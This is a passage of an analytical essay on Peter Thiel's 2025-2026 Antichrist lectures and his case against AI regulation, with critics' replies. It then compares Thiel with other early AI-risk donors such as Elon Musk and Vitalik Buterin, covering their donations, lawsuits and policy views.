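Thiel also has an argument for a low value of *e*. He told Robinson that the world state might eventually fail, so people would suffer the tyranny and then the catastrophe anyway. He would also add a term to the right-hand side for the harm from lost growth, since he expects stagnation to make politics more authoritarian.

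Thiel's fear of a surveillance state is partly a reason to slow some kinds of AI, because AI can itself help a tyrant. Thiel said so in 2018 when he called AI communist, and Bostrom's Panopticon would use AI to watch the recordings. If uncontrolled AI raised the chance of tyranny from 2 to 6 percent, for example, controls that left it at 5 percent would reduce that risk as well as the risk from AI itself.

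The formula also presents only two policies, but limited controls might remove much of the danger while adding little to the risk of tyranny. That would be the "narrow path" Thiel says he wants, though he is vague about what it would involve. When Robinson asked what people should do, Thiel said they should start by thinking very hard. His most practical advice was that countries should choose trade negotiators who don't believe in free trade, because they will hold out for better terms. By the same reasoning, someone who dreads world government should negotiate an AI treaty.

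### Objections from scripture and history

In 1 Thessalonians 5:3, Paul describes people who feel secure and say "peace and safety" just before destruction overtakes them. The verse doesn't mention the Antichrist, and most readers don't take the phrase as his slogan. Commentators often compare the verse with Jeremiah's complaint about false prophets who promised peace when there was none. On this reading, the people in trouble are those who say that everything is fine, and someone warning about AI looks more like Jeremiah than like the Antichrist.

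Arc, a magazine about religion and politics, similarly objects that the Antichrist of biblical and medieval sources takes part in Armageddon, whereas Thiel's gains power by warning about it. The magazine adds that Christians have traditionally counted prudence as a virtue, while Thiel treats it as a sin when it slows technology.

Thiel can answer that he takes the Bible seriously but not completely literally, and that he is speculating about how an old prophecy might come true in a world with nuclear weapons. That is a fair defense of the speculation. But if he added the link between fear of catastrophe and the Antichrist himself, he can't cite the Bible as evidence for it, and the link has to be judged as a claim about politics.

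Cowen thought the world was more likely to break up than to unite, citing the Balkans, the Middle East, and the difficulty China would have taking over India. Thiel replied that he too would have expected chaos after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but that governments responded with the Patriot Act and close tracking of money, and that it is now hard even to keep an illegal Swiss bank account. This is good evidence that fear can increase surveillance, but weaker evidence for a world state, because each government kept its own power and mostly used the new tools for itself.

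Thiel made a better case to Douthat when he said that much of the world already defers to American regulators on drugs and nuclear reactors. Regulation can spread across borders without conquest, and a rule about AI might spread the same way. But a country can stop copying an American rule, an option that subjects of the world state he describes would not have.

Cowen also asked what Thiel would measure to judge whether the West would keep muddling through. Thiel refused to name anything and said it was not "a really empirical question." His reason was that a long run of good luck doesn't prove the luck will continue, and people worried about AI risk say the same about extinction. But if nothing could count as evidence that the world is moving away from tyranny, no one can find out whether he is right to fear tyranny more than AI.

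### The size of AI

Thiel told Robinson in October 2024 that AI was "on par with the Internet in the late 90s." He repeated the estimate to Douthat the following June, adding that AI was more than nothing and less than a total transformation of society, and that he wasn't sure it could end the stagnation. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If AI can't end the stagnation, slowing it does less harm than he suggests. If it can, it must be powerful enough to change the physical world, which makes the people who fear it harder to dismiss. He could reply that even a modest source of growth is valuable when there is no other.

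The economic evidence from 2026 is still compatible with his estimate. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent. In September, MIT Sloan reported findings by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. The late-1990s internet also took years to show up in most companies' results.

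The estimate looks much weaker as an upper limit. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code it added to its own software, up from a few percent before February 2025. That is the company's own figure, and people still direct the work, but the internet of the 1990s did not write the code for its own next version. If AI is starting to speed up AI research, its size today is a poor guide to its size in a few years, and Thiel's case against controls depends on it staying fairly small.

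## The Antichrist lectures and the replies, 2025–2026

In his interviews, Thiel mostly described the Antichrist as a type of ruler, though he told Douthat in June 2025 that in today's world it was far more likely to be Greta Thunberg than an evil scientist. From that September, he connected the idea with many more living people in lectures and essays over more than a year. Yudkowsky, whose institute he had once helped to fund, was among the first he added. By the end, his main targets were Pope Leo XIV and former president Barack Obama, who both want safeguards on AI. Thiel gave many of the talks in private, so his exact words are better documented in some cases than in others.

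| Date | Occasion | How his words became public |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | Four lectures in San Francisco | Leaked recordings |
| Autumn 2025 | "Voyages to the End of the World" | Essay in *First Things* |
| January 2026 | Closed talk in Paris | Newspaper reports |
| March 2026 | Four closed lectures in Rome | Newspaper reports and his own later essay |
| June 30, 2026 | Aspen Ideas Festival | Press coverage |
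| July 2026 | "The Pope and the Antichrist" | Essay in *First Things* |
| September 24, 2026 | Appearance in Berlin | Video |
| September 28–October 19, 2026 | Four lectures in Nashville | Leaked recordings and accounts by people who attended |

### San Francisco

Thiel gave the first series at the Commonwealth Club, a public affairs forum, over four weeks from September 15, 2025. He had already lectured on the subject at Oxford, Harvard and the University of Austin, according to The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*. Tickets in San Francisco cost $200 and the talks were off the record, but The Washington Post (2025) soon obtained recordings. The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to Thiel, checked leaked transcripts against the audio and noted in *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* that Reuters and the *Guardian* had confirmed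 theirs too. Because so many outlets had copies, the quotations are nearly as reliable as those from a public speech. Thiel may not have minded the leak. Clarke (2025), in *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'*, quotes him telling the audience that secrecy was "a pretty good marketing shtick."

In the opening lecture, Thiel said that the Antichrist of the 17th or 18th century would have been a Dr. Strangelove, a scientist doing evil and crazy science, according to Gizmodo's report on the Post's recording. The Antichrist of the 21st century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science." SpaceDaily quotes his next line, "It's someone like Greta [Thunberg] or Eliezer [Yudkowsky]." In 2022, three years before the lecture, Thiel had used "Luddite" for people who had lost their nerve.

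In the second lecture, Thiel gave Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg a lower rank. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, quotes him calling them "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science."

Yudkowsky comes closest to fitting this description, since he wants a worldwide halt, but only to one technology, not science as a whole. Bostrom's case for strong global governance depends on a hypothesis that he calls an open question. Thunberg hardly fits, since she is best known for telling governments to listen to climate scientists.

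Thiel also discussed people outside the AI debate. RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* reports that a friend had urged him to tell the room that Bill Gates was the Antichrist, and that Thiel called Gates a "Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde-type." Arc lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as another candidate, but RELEVANT says Thiel ruled him out because "the Antichrist is popular," so Thiel may have mentioned Andreessen only to reject the idea.

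The remark about popularity helps explain what came later. If the Antichrist has to be popular, a pope or a former president is a much better candidate than Yudkowsky. But the remark also makes broad public support for a rule on AI look sinister, even though laws in a democracy are supposed to pass with such support.

Thiel cited tax treaties, sanctions and financial surveillance as evidence that a world government was already forming. "It's become quite difficult to hide one's money," he complained. The argument extends what he had told Cowen about Swiss bank accounts and has the same weakness, because countries that sign tax treaties keep their own tax rates and can withdraw.

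*JD Vance's Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist*, published in the newsletter Letters from Leo, says that Thiel also mentioned the pope by name in San Francisco and suggested that he had encouraged Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, to ignore the pope's moral advice. Thiel had given $15 million to the group supporting Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. The newsletter's author, Christopher Hale, is a committed defender of Leo, but several news organizations had recordings of the lectures he described.

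### "Voyages to the End of the World," Paris and Rome

Thiel and Sam Wolfe wrote "Voyages to the End of the World," which appeared in the November 2025 issue of *First Things*, according to the magazine's *Where Is the Antichrist?*. The essay is mainly about *New Atlantis*, the philosopher Francis Bacon's 17th-century story about an ideal island devoted to science. IBTimes UK's *Peter Thiel Warns AI Could 'Summon the Antichrist'* quotes the essay's central question, whether modern science will "summon or suppress the Antichrist."

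In the lectures, Thiel had described stopping science as the mark of the Antichrist, but the essay allows that science itself might bring him. According to a blog summary, Awesome Capital's *Voyages To The End Of The World* (2026), the essay warns about a civilization whose technical power grows faster than its moral wisdom, and about people who expect technology to save them. The blog is a weak source for the essay's argument, but if its summary is accurate, Thiel and Wolfe shared a concern with the people Thiel had just called legionnaires, since Yudkowsky also complains that people are gaining a power they don't know how to use.

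In January 2026 Thiel gave a closed-door talk in Paris. Fortune, relying on reports in *Le Monde* and Politico, says he connected the Antichrist with the "end of modernity" and used Thunberg as a central example. He treated environmentalism, technology regulation and global governance as parts of one movement. There is little sign that he said anything new about AI.

Thiel's Rome lectures in March drew a much stronger reaction because of their location. He spoke to an invited audience in the Palazzo Orsini Taverna, close to Vatican City. The Advocate's *'Agent of chaos' Peter Thiel is lecturing on the Antichrist* reports that the organizers banned journalists and recording devices, and that their invitations described the lectures as "anchored on science and technology." Early reports had connected the event with the Angelicum, where Pope Leo wrote his doctoral thesis, but the university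 denied organizing it. According to the National Catholic Reporter, the Catholic universities first associated with the lectures later denied any official involvement. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reports in its headline that Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous."

Paolo Benanti, a priest who had advised Pope Francis on AI, wrote one of the best-known replies. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026) reports that he repudiated the plan for the Rome lectures and compared it to "theological regime change." His essay is titled "American Heresy: Should Peter Thiel Be Burned At The Stake?", according to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome*. As a theologian and an adviser on AI, Benanti is well placed to judge both the religious and the technological parts of Thiel's case. But the charge of regime change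 concerns what Thiel is trying to do to Christian teaching, and doesn't address whether he is right that fear of AI will lead to tyranny.

James Martin, an American priest and author, gave *The Advocate* a simpler reason for ignoring the lectures. Jesus says in the Gospels that even he does not know when the end will come, so Christians should not speculate about who the Antichrist is or when he will arrive. This is a good answer to anyone naming candidates, but it does not address the political claim that AI treaties lead to world government, which people can assess without an opinion on the date of the apocalypse.

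### The quarrel with Pope Leo

Leo published his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, in May 2026. *Magnifica Humanitas* is a book-length text about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Letters from Leo's *In Fourth Attack, Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV of Using AI* says the encyclical condemns the use of AI in warfare and warns against an AI arms race. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch.

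Five weeks later, Thiel told the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado that Pope Leo was inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation (Walters, 2026, *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, CNN). He presumably meant that China gains if Western countries regulate AI and China doesn't.

Combined with the lectures, this gives Thiel a dilemma for anyone who favors regulation. Rules that bind only the West help China, while rules that also bind China need an enforcer, which he thinks would end up ruling the world. This is a better argument than any of his remarks about individual people, because it explains why he objects to modest national rules as well as to a global ban.

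There are two ways out of the dilemma. Some rules, such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents, put a country at very little disadvantage in a race, so China would gain almost nothing from them. Two rivals can also sign an agreement that each side can verify for itself and leave if the other cheats, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles. Thiel also weakened the first half of the dilemma when he suggested to Rogan that China might slow AI on its own. If it did, a pope's call for everybody to slow down would not obviously help China.

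Thiel's second essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist," came out in mid-July, again co-written with Wolfe. Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) translates the opening. Thiel writes there that he is interested in the Antichrist mainly because nobody else talks about him, and that Christians in most earlier periods would have taken this silence as a sign that the Antichrist was about to arrive. Thiel had expected the Church to ignore his visit to Rome, but he found photographers waiting outside.

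Most of the published controversy about the essay concerned popes rather than AI. Thiel presented Benedict XVI (Joseph Ratzinger) as a pope who thought he was living at the end of time. According to RELEVANT, Thiel also suggested that Pope Francis could have been the Antichrist. Because Francis died in 2025 without gaining power over the world, this makes sense only if Thiel meant an earlier example of the type. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* objects that the essay applies the word "Antichrist" to theologians who favor peace and dialogue between religions. The word is less useful as a warning about AI if it covers anyone who works for peace between religions.

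David Gibson, who directs the Center on Religion and Culture at Fordham University, analyzed the lectures for *The Verge*. According to RELEVANT's summary, he argued that Benedict's writing about the apocalypse concerned the future of the Church and was not a countdown to the end of the world. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) likewise argues that Thiel misunderstands Benedict.

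Gibson also argues that Americans talk about the end times constantly, from the religious revivals of the 18th century to the *Left Behind* novels, and that Thiel's views are "a fairly standard-issue American evangelical worldview." Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, likewise calls it untrue that no one discusses the Antichrist. This matters because Thiel relies on that neglect to explain why people should worry more about the Antichrist than about nuclear war or AI. He could narrow the claim to universities and government, where probably hardly anyone discusses the Antichrist. But the silence he finds ominous would then exist only in the circles he knows, while millions of churchgoers have been watching for the Antichrist for generations.

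Farrow adds that Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian theologian, introduced Thiel to the ideas of Carl Schmitt decades ago. Thiel was therefore thinking about the force that restrains the Antichrist long before anyone proposed an AI treaty, and he applied his theology to AI researchers only much later.

Thiel repeated his Aspen charge about China on September 24 in Berlin, where the publisher Axel Springer gave him an award. Letters from Leo quotes him calling the pope "a useful idiot for the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) and includes video in which he first concedes that "maybe it was too harsh."

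### Nashville

The Nashville series ran on four Monday evenings, from September 28 to October 19, in the Masonic Grand Lodge of Tennessee, and drew hundreds of people. The organizers barred journalists, pens and notebooks from the first lecture. The *Nashville Scene* had several full transcripts and recordings less than an hour after it ended, according to Motycka's *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures*.

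*Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes the first two lectures, of which Politico obtained recordings. Thiel told the audience that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI." He had reportedly made a similar complaint to Altman in 2023, but only about OpenAI, saying that Yudkowsky had programmed half of its staff.

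In the remarks that became public, Thiel offered no evidence that anyone had been "brainwashed" into their beliefs. Effective altruists can reply that they persuaded people with arguments, as Thiel was trying to do in Nashville. Many of the people who worry about AI risk have also helped build the systems. Two weeks before the first lecture, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on companies to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could catch up, and Altman and Musk publicly backed him. Altman had dismissed Thiel's warning, so it is unlikely that effective altruists had brainwashed him.

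Thiel had a different explanation for politicians and clergy. He said many people know AI is unpopular and want to use that "to boost their own popularity," and he counted Obama and the pope among them. In his view, the Democrats had no ideas but could at least oppose AI. Obama's request was fairly mild and far short of a world government. At a September fundraiser, he told the House Democratic leader that the party should prepare a framework for a public conversation about AI policy if it won back the House.

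The harshest accusation was that Leo had taken up AI to distract people from the Church's child sex abuse scandals. Letters from Leo answers that he named AI as a priority on May 10, 2025, two days after his election, when he explained that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution. It adds that he signed the encyclical on the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's letter on that subject. Leo also met abuse survivors in Rome, Madrid and Lourdes, though survivors' groups left out of the Madrid meeting protested outside.

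The dates show that Leo did not take up AI during a new crisis. They can't entirely rule out that he wanted to draw attention away from the abuse scandals, since those are much older than his papacy and any new pope might want to change the subject. But Thiel gave no evidence for his accusation. Even if it were true, it would not help his case against regulation, because a pope with cynical motives could still be right about AI.

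Thiel seems to have remained doubtful about how much AI can do. *Pirate Wires*, a site founded by the chief marketing officer of Thiel's firm Founders Fund, had permission to describe the lectures and published an account of about 10,000 words. Talking Points Memo's *A Spooky Halloween With Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* (2026) mocks that account and summarizes it as saying that Thiel thinks AI won't do enough to end the stagnation and that he wants people to become fully transhuman and go to Mars. If that summary is accurate, he still has the hopes he thinks Yudkowsky's group gave up.

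In the last lecture, Thiel called Nashville "arguably the global capital of Protestantism" and told the audience to "fight" in the battle of ideas, according to Letters from Leo's *The Global Capital of Protestantism*, which relies on a recording. *PETER THIEL WARNS THAT A FUTURE DEMOCRATIC PRESIDENT WHO WANTS TO REGULATE* (Uniting Now, 2026), a November 8 newsletter post, gives a reason for the appeal to Protestants. In its account of the leaked recordings, Thiel doubted that the Vatican would stand up to a future Democratic president who might use technology regulation to build a one-world government. He equated this president with the Antichrist. The post is second-hand and deserves little weight, though the idea is consistent with what he had said about Obama.

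Thiel never settled on a candidate for the Antichrist. After some six hours of lectures, Motycka concluded in the *Scene* article *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* that he had not delivered. VisuNews (2026), in *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise*, found the third and fourth lectures more concrete about who the Antichrist might be, but thought Thiel was hedging his bets like an investor. By then the suspects had included a climate activist, an AI researcher, a software billionaire, a dead pope and a future president, and a theory that fits all of them gives believers very little help in identifying the Antichrist.

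### Friends and mockers

Many responses mocked Thiel. *South Park* made fun of his interest in biblical prophecy in October 2025, and people dressed as Satanists and witches gathered outside the Commonwealth Club with signs hailing him. Talking Points Memo calls the Nashville lectures "billionaire mumbo jumbo," and The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern* collects insults from foreign reviewers. The more common complaint is that his Antichrist resembles the people who want to regulate his businesses. That complaint is about his motives, and neither it nor the mockery shows that he is wrong.

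Lonsdale, who has known Thiel for almost 25 years, thinks people should take the lectures seriously because of who is giving them. He says it would be reasonable to ignore a random person talking about the Antichrist, but that Thiel made the first investment in Facebook and wrote Silicon Valley's first check to Donald Trump. That record is a good reason to listen to Thiel about companies and perhaps elections, but a weaker reason to trust him about the end of the world. A venture capitalist can be wrong about most of his investments and still become rich from a few, whereas a society that wrongly gives up on controlling a dangerous technology may not get another chance.

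Reason gives a more useful defense. It calls the lectures' warning about one-world government "unmistakably libertarian" and compares it with *Crisis and Leviathan*, a 1987 book by the economist Robert Higgs. Higgs argued that governments gain powers during wars and depressions and give back only some of them afterward. This gives Thiel's theory a mechanism that people can check against history without relying on prophecy. The mechanism also works when the danger is real and everyone involved is honest, which makes it more plausible than a theory about legionnaires. But Higgs was explaining how the US government grew, and Thiel still has to explain why national governments would hand their new powers to a world government.

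### Would the Antichrist stop technology?

The best objection to the lectures came from Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse*, a conservative and openly Christian article that expresses many of Thiel's own fears. In Thiel's story, the Antichrist wins people over by using immense technological power to protect them, then halts progress because new inventions might threaten him. The article disputes this motive, because the Antichrist would owe his position to technology and the next breakthrough seems at least as likely to strengthen him as to expose him.

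Thiel could answer that tyrants do restrict technology when other people have it. The Soviet Union built missiles and spacecraft while it kept photocopiers under guard. A world ruler might do the same with AI, keeping the most capable systems for his own police and banning them for everyone else. This danger is believable, but it differs from the one in the lectures, where the ruler is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science."

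The UnPopulist makes a related objection, that Thiel's own technology is helping to build the powerful state he says he fears. Palantir's customers include police forces and immigration authorities. Chua-Eoan (2026), in *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Tour Steps onto the Pope's Turf*, also finds it paradoxical that Thiel warns of a global empire yet wants a technological system to restrain evil. Thiel could reply that he is strengthening the United States against worse powers. But he also thinks the United States could itself become the Antichrist, so by his own account, better surveillance software for the American government increases both the protection and the danger.

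If the real danger is a ruler who keeps AI for himself, the test of any proposed control is whether it exempts the people enforcing it. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal does well on this test because its limit on computing power would also apply to governments and armies. A rule that stopped private companies from training powerful models but let a defense ministry do so would do much worse, even if its supporters had never called for peace and safety.

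## Elon Musk and other early donors compared with Thiel

Several other people with technology fortunes paid for early work on AI risk, and some of them later quarreled with the groups they had funded. That doesn't mean they all made the same turn as Thiel. For a donor to count as a similar case, three things should be true:

1. The donor gave before 2020.
2. The money paid for work on AI risk, and not only for building AI.
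3. The donor later attacked the idea of AI risk or the movement around it, and not only an organization.

The cutoff date excludes people who became involved after AI risk had become a popular cause. The condition about attacks needs the words "or the movement" because Thiel concedes that the fears about AI have some truth to them. He directs his harshest criticism at the people who hold those fears and at what they want governments to do.

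### Musk's lunch with Hassabis

Elon Musk became alarmed about AI at a lunch with Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) places the lunch in 2012, in the canteen of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk explained that people living on Mars could preserve human consciousness if a world war or an asteroid destroyed civilization on Earth. Hassabis suggested adding superintelligent machines to the list of dangers. Musk was silent for a while, then decided Hassabis might be right.

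According to Isaacson, Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor its work. That was more than twice Thiel's investment. In June 2014, a few months after Google bought DeepMind, Musk told CNBC that he had wanted to keep an eye on AI and was not looking for a return. That explanation came after the fact, but it fits Isaacson's report that Musk tried and failed to arrange a rival purchase to keep the company away from Google. A small shareholder can learn what a laboratory is doing but has little power to change it, which helps explain why Musk later started his own.

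### What the $10 million bought

Musk's largest gift for work on AI risk was the $10 million he gave in January 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the cosmologist Max Tegmark and four others had founded the year before. Musk had just attended the institute's conference on the future of AI, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which he advised (CSER 2015). Many prominent researchers had also signed an open letter calling for work on making AI safe. Musk explained his gift by saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Siegel 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). By his own account, he was following expert opinion, whereas Thiel had started giving nine years earlier, when hardly any experts took the subject seriously.

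The gift paid for a research competition. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The winners were to share about $7 million over up to three years, with another $4 million held back for whatever looked most promising. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's money, about a sixth of the first round.

Some of the projects were about how to give a machine good goals, the problem that had defeated Yudkowsky. Owain Evans and his colleagues wanted AI systems to infer what people value from their choices. Existing methods were based on the assumption that people always act in the best way to get what they want. If someone put off a task, a system using these methods would infer that they didn't care about it, when they might just be procrastinating. The team planned to account for such weaknesses in the calculation.

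Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked on probability and logic with MIRI, proposed a system that does what it predicts its human operator would have done if involved. People would then not have to approve every decision, which becomes slow and expensive as AI improves. He acknowledged the obvious weakness that the system could predict wrongly and do harm.

Other grants covered the economic effects of AI, human control over weapons, and who should pay when an autonomous machine injures someone. These topics had little to do with extinction, so the program was broader than MIRI's research and easier for a cautious academic to support.

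The Future of Life Institute's largest listed grant for a research center, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge center on AI policy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant would make Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute the largest in the world on its subject. MIRI's Benja Fallenstein won a grant to study how to keep a superintelligence aligned with human interests. Anna Salamon received $111,757 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught the rationalists' methods.

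Musk thus helped fund organizations where Bostrom and Yudkowsky worked, two of the three people Thiel would call "legionnaires of the Antichrist" ten years later. Musk didn't choose the recipients, so who received money is better evidence of what Tegmark's group valued than of his own views. But he clearly gave before 2020, and the money funded work on AI risk.

### From OpenAI's co-founder to its opponent

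Musk gave far more to OpenAI, which he helped launch at the end of 2015: $38 million during its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2020) describes OpenAI as originally a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind, which fits his failed attempt to stop the sale. This money is harder to classify than the 2015 gift because OpenAI did some safety research but mainly built AI.

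Musk left OpenAI in 2018. OpenAI's announcement at the time mentioned a possible conflict with Tesla, his car company, which was developing its own AI. In 2024, OpenAI published a more critical explanation in a post called *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. It claimed that during talks about creating a for-profit company, Musk had asked for majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and that he had later suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. The post included some of his emails, but OpenAI selected them while defending itself against a lawsuit from him, so the record is incomplete and one-sided.

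If the account is accurate, the break was about control. Musk's fear of AI could still be sincere, since a person who thinks AI could kill everyone, and who trusts himself more than anybody else, has a strong reason to want to be in charge. But a person who only wants power would behave the same way.

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. The trial was in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to reject his claims. They found that he had sued too late. The Free Press Journal gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so the cutoffs for a lawsuit filed in 2024 fell in 2021 and 2022.

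The verdict form required jurors to stop if they found the claims too old, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis. They never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its findings on May 20.

Musk responded that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when, according to The Decoder (2026). He also warned that the ruling would damage charitable giving in America. Both complaints are about broken promises to a donor, and a person could make them regardless of their views on AI risk.

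The dispute continues, but it has moved further from AI risk. Musk announced an appeal in May but had not formally filed it when Mondaq's analysis appeared, some time after August 10. Other claims in the case were still open, which normally delays an appeal, and the judge had not ruled on his request for an early final judgment. The open claims are that OpenAI and Microsoft used exclusive deals over technology and computing power to shut out competitors, including Musk's company xAI. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubt about them because of the "fierce competition" in AI, and has appointed a mediator.

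Musk's companies have also brought two cases. A federal judge dismissed a claim that OpenAI had stolen xAI's trade secrets, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The other case alleged that Apple and OpenAI had denied rival chatbots, including Musk's Grok, equal terms on the iPhone. Apple settled in September. The case against OpenAI goes to trial in Texas on March 15, 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

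Rivalry explains much of Musk's fight with OpenAI, and his older grievance about the nonprofit probably explains some of it. He first sued the company the year after he started xAI, and suing over which chatbot comes with a phone makes far more sense for a competitor than for a campaigner for AI safety.

### What Musk still fears

In October 2014 Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon." Musk's demon was AI itself, whereas Thiel's later lectures associated the Antichrist with people who call for stopping it.

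Musk has kept warning about AI ever since, including while building it. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. "Leading AGI developers will not heed this warning, but at least it was said," he commented. Musk did not heed it either, and Nevada records show that he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, on March 9, about two weeks before the letter came out.

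When he presented xAI that July, Musk said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but didn't think this was realistic, so he would try to build a good one. He planned to make an AI whose main goal was to understand the universe. He argued that it would be friendly because a world with people in it is more interesting than one without them.

Musk's plan for a curious, truth-seeking AI is close to what Yudkowsky believed as a teenager, that a machine in search of truth would end up behaving well, and it has a similar gap. Even if a curious AI found people interesting, it might find something else more interesting, or prefer to study a few people in a cage. The plan may be a poor one, but Musk offered it as an answer to AI risk, which suggests he had not dismissed the danger.

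Musk has also supported a law that would have burdened his own AI company. In August 2024 he said California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, though he called it a tough call that would upset some people. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Musk's support for the bill is better evidence of what he believed than his signing a letter he expected everyone to ignore, though a company trying to catch up may also gain from rules that slow the leaders.

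Musk's attitude to Anthropic shows that we can infer little about his view of the danger from his feuds. In February 2026 he attacked the company's AI on X, his social network, as biased against white and Asian people and men, and called this "misanthropic." Seven months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his call to slow frontier AI, and Musk posted "Dario is right." The Indian news agency ANI reported the exchange and noted that Altman had also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Musk's post did not commit him to anything, but he was publicly agreeing with a rival he disliked about slowing AI, the point that Thiel finds most sinister.

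There is less evidence of Musk's view of effective altruists. In August 2022 he recommended *What We Owe the Future*, a book by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and called it "a close match for my philosophy." After Altman's dismissal in November 2023, which others blamed on effective altruists, Musk defended the director Ilya Sutskever, saying he had a good moral compass. Insulting particular effective altruists would not put Musk in Thiel's position unless he also believed that their worry about AI was false or that the movement itself was the danger.

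The best case for counting Musk as a convert is that he asked everyone to pause AI development and then joined the race to build AGI. In *Finances*, the Future of Life Institute credits him with its first research money but states that it accepts nothing from companies trying to build AGI, including his SpaceXAI. Musk may have made the danger worse, but he has not told people that it doesn't exist or that those who fear it are the real threat, so he doesn't meet the third condition.

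### Vitalik Buterin and the politics of AI safety

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin comes closer to Thiel in one respect, because he has criticized how a group he funded uses politics. He was an early donor, and in January 2018 MIRI announced that he had given it about $764,000 in Ethereum's currency during its winter fundraiser.

His much larger gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2021 came about by accident. He owned a huge amount of a joke cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu, and gave half of it to a Covid relief fund in India and half to the institute. So few people were buying the coin that he expected the institute to get $10 million to $25 million. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, it got about $500 million, which is 50 times what Musk gave.

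On March 13, 2026, Buterin published a long statement about his gift to the Future of Life Institute. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reproduces the beginning, in which he says that people often connected him with the institute's policies and that he wanted to explain where he agreed and disagreed. He wrote that the institute had shown him a plan covering all the major risks to humanity when he donated, but had since gone through "an internal pivot" and made cultural and political action its main method.

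According to a second article on MEXC, he worried that restrictions meant to prevent engineered diseases, backed by political enforcement, could eventually lead to a ban on open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He would rather fund defenses, such as secure computer hardware and early detection of pandemics. He calls this approach d/acc, short for defensive acceleration. It aims to speed up the technologies that protect people, so that there is less need to control everything else.

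The Future of Life Institute's accounts allow a rough check of his complaint. The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $5.8 million (about 13 percent) on media and outreach. Grants to other charities made up 58 percent. The institute therefore seems to do more than campaign, but the grant recipients may campaign too, and spending on its own policy staff falls under other headings.

Buterin's fear that protection from catastrophe will turn into control resembles Thiel's. But Buterin directs it at the Future of Life Institute's methods, and he still worries about AI risk. Fortune (2023), discussing an essay he published that year, describes him as considering how people can avoid becoming pets of machines. In March 2026 he still praised some of the institute's recent work.

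In *d/acc: one year later*, an essay from January 2025, Vitalik Buterin suggested a way to stop AI if making companies legally liable for harm proved too weak. Governments could prepare to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would run only if several international bodies approved them every week. The approval would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running. This addresses the most serious version of Thiel's worry, that a ruler would ban AI for everyone else. But it would also be the kind of worldwide control over computing that Thiel warned Joe Rogan about, which shows that Buterin has not come round to Thiel's view.

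### Reid Hoffman's opposition to a pause

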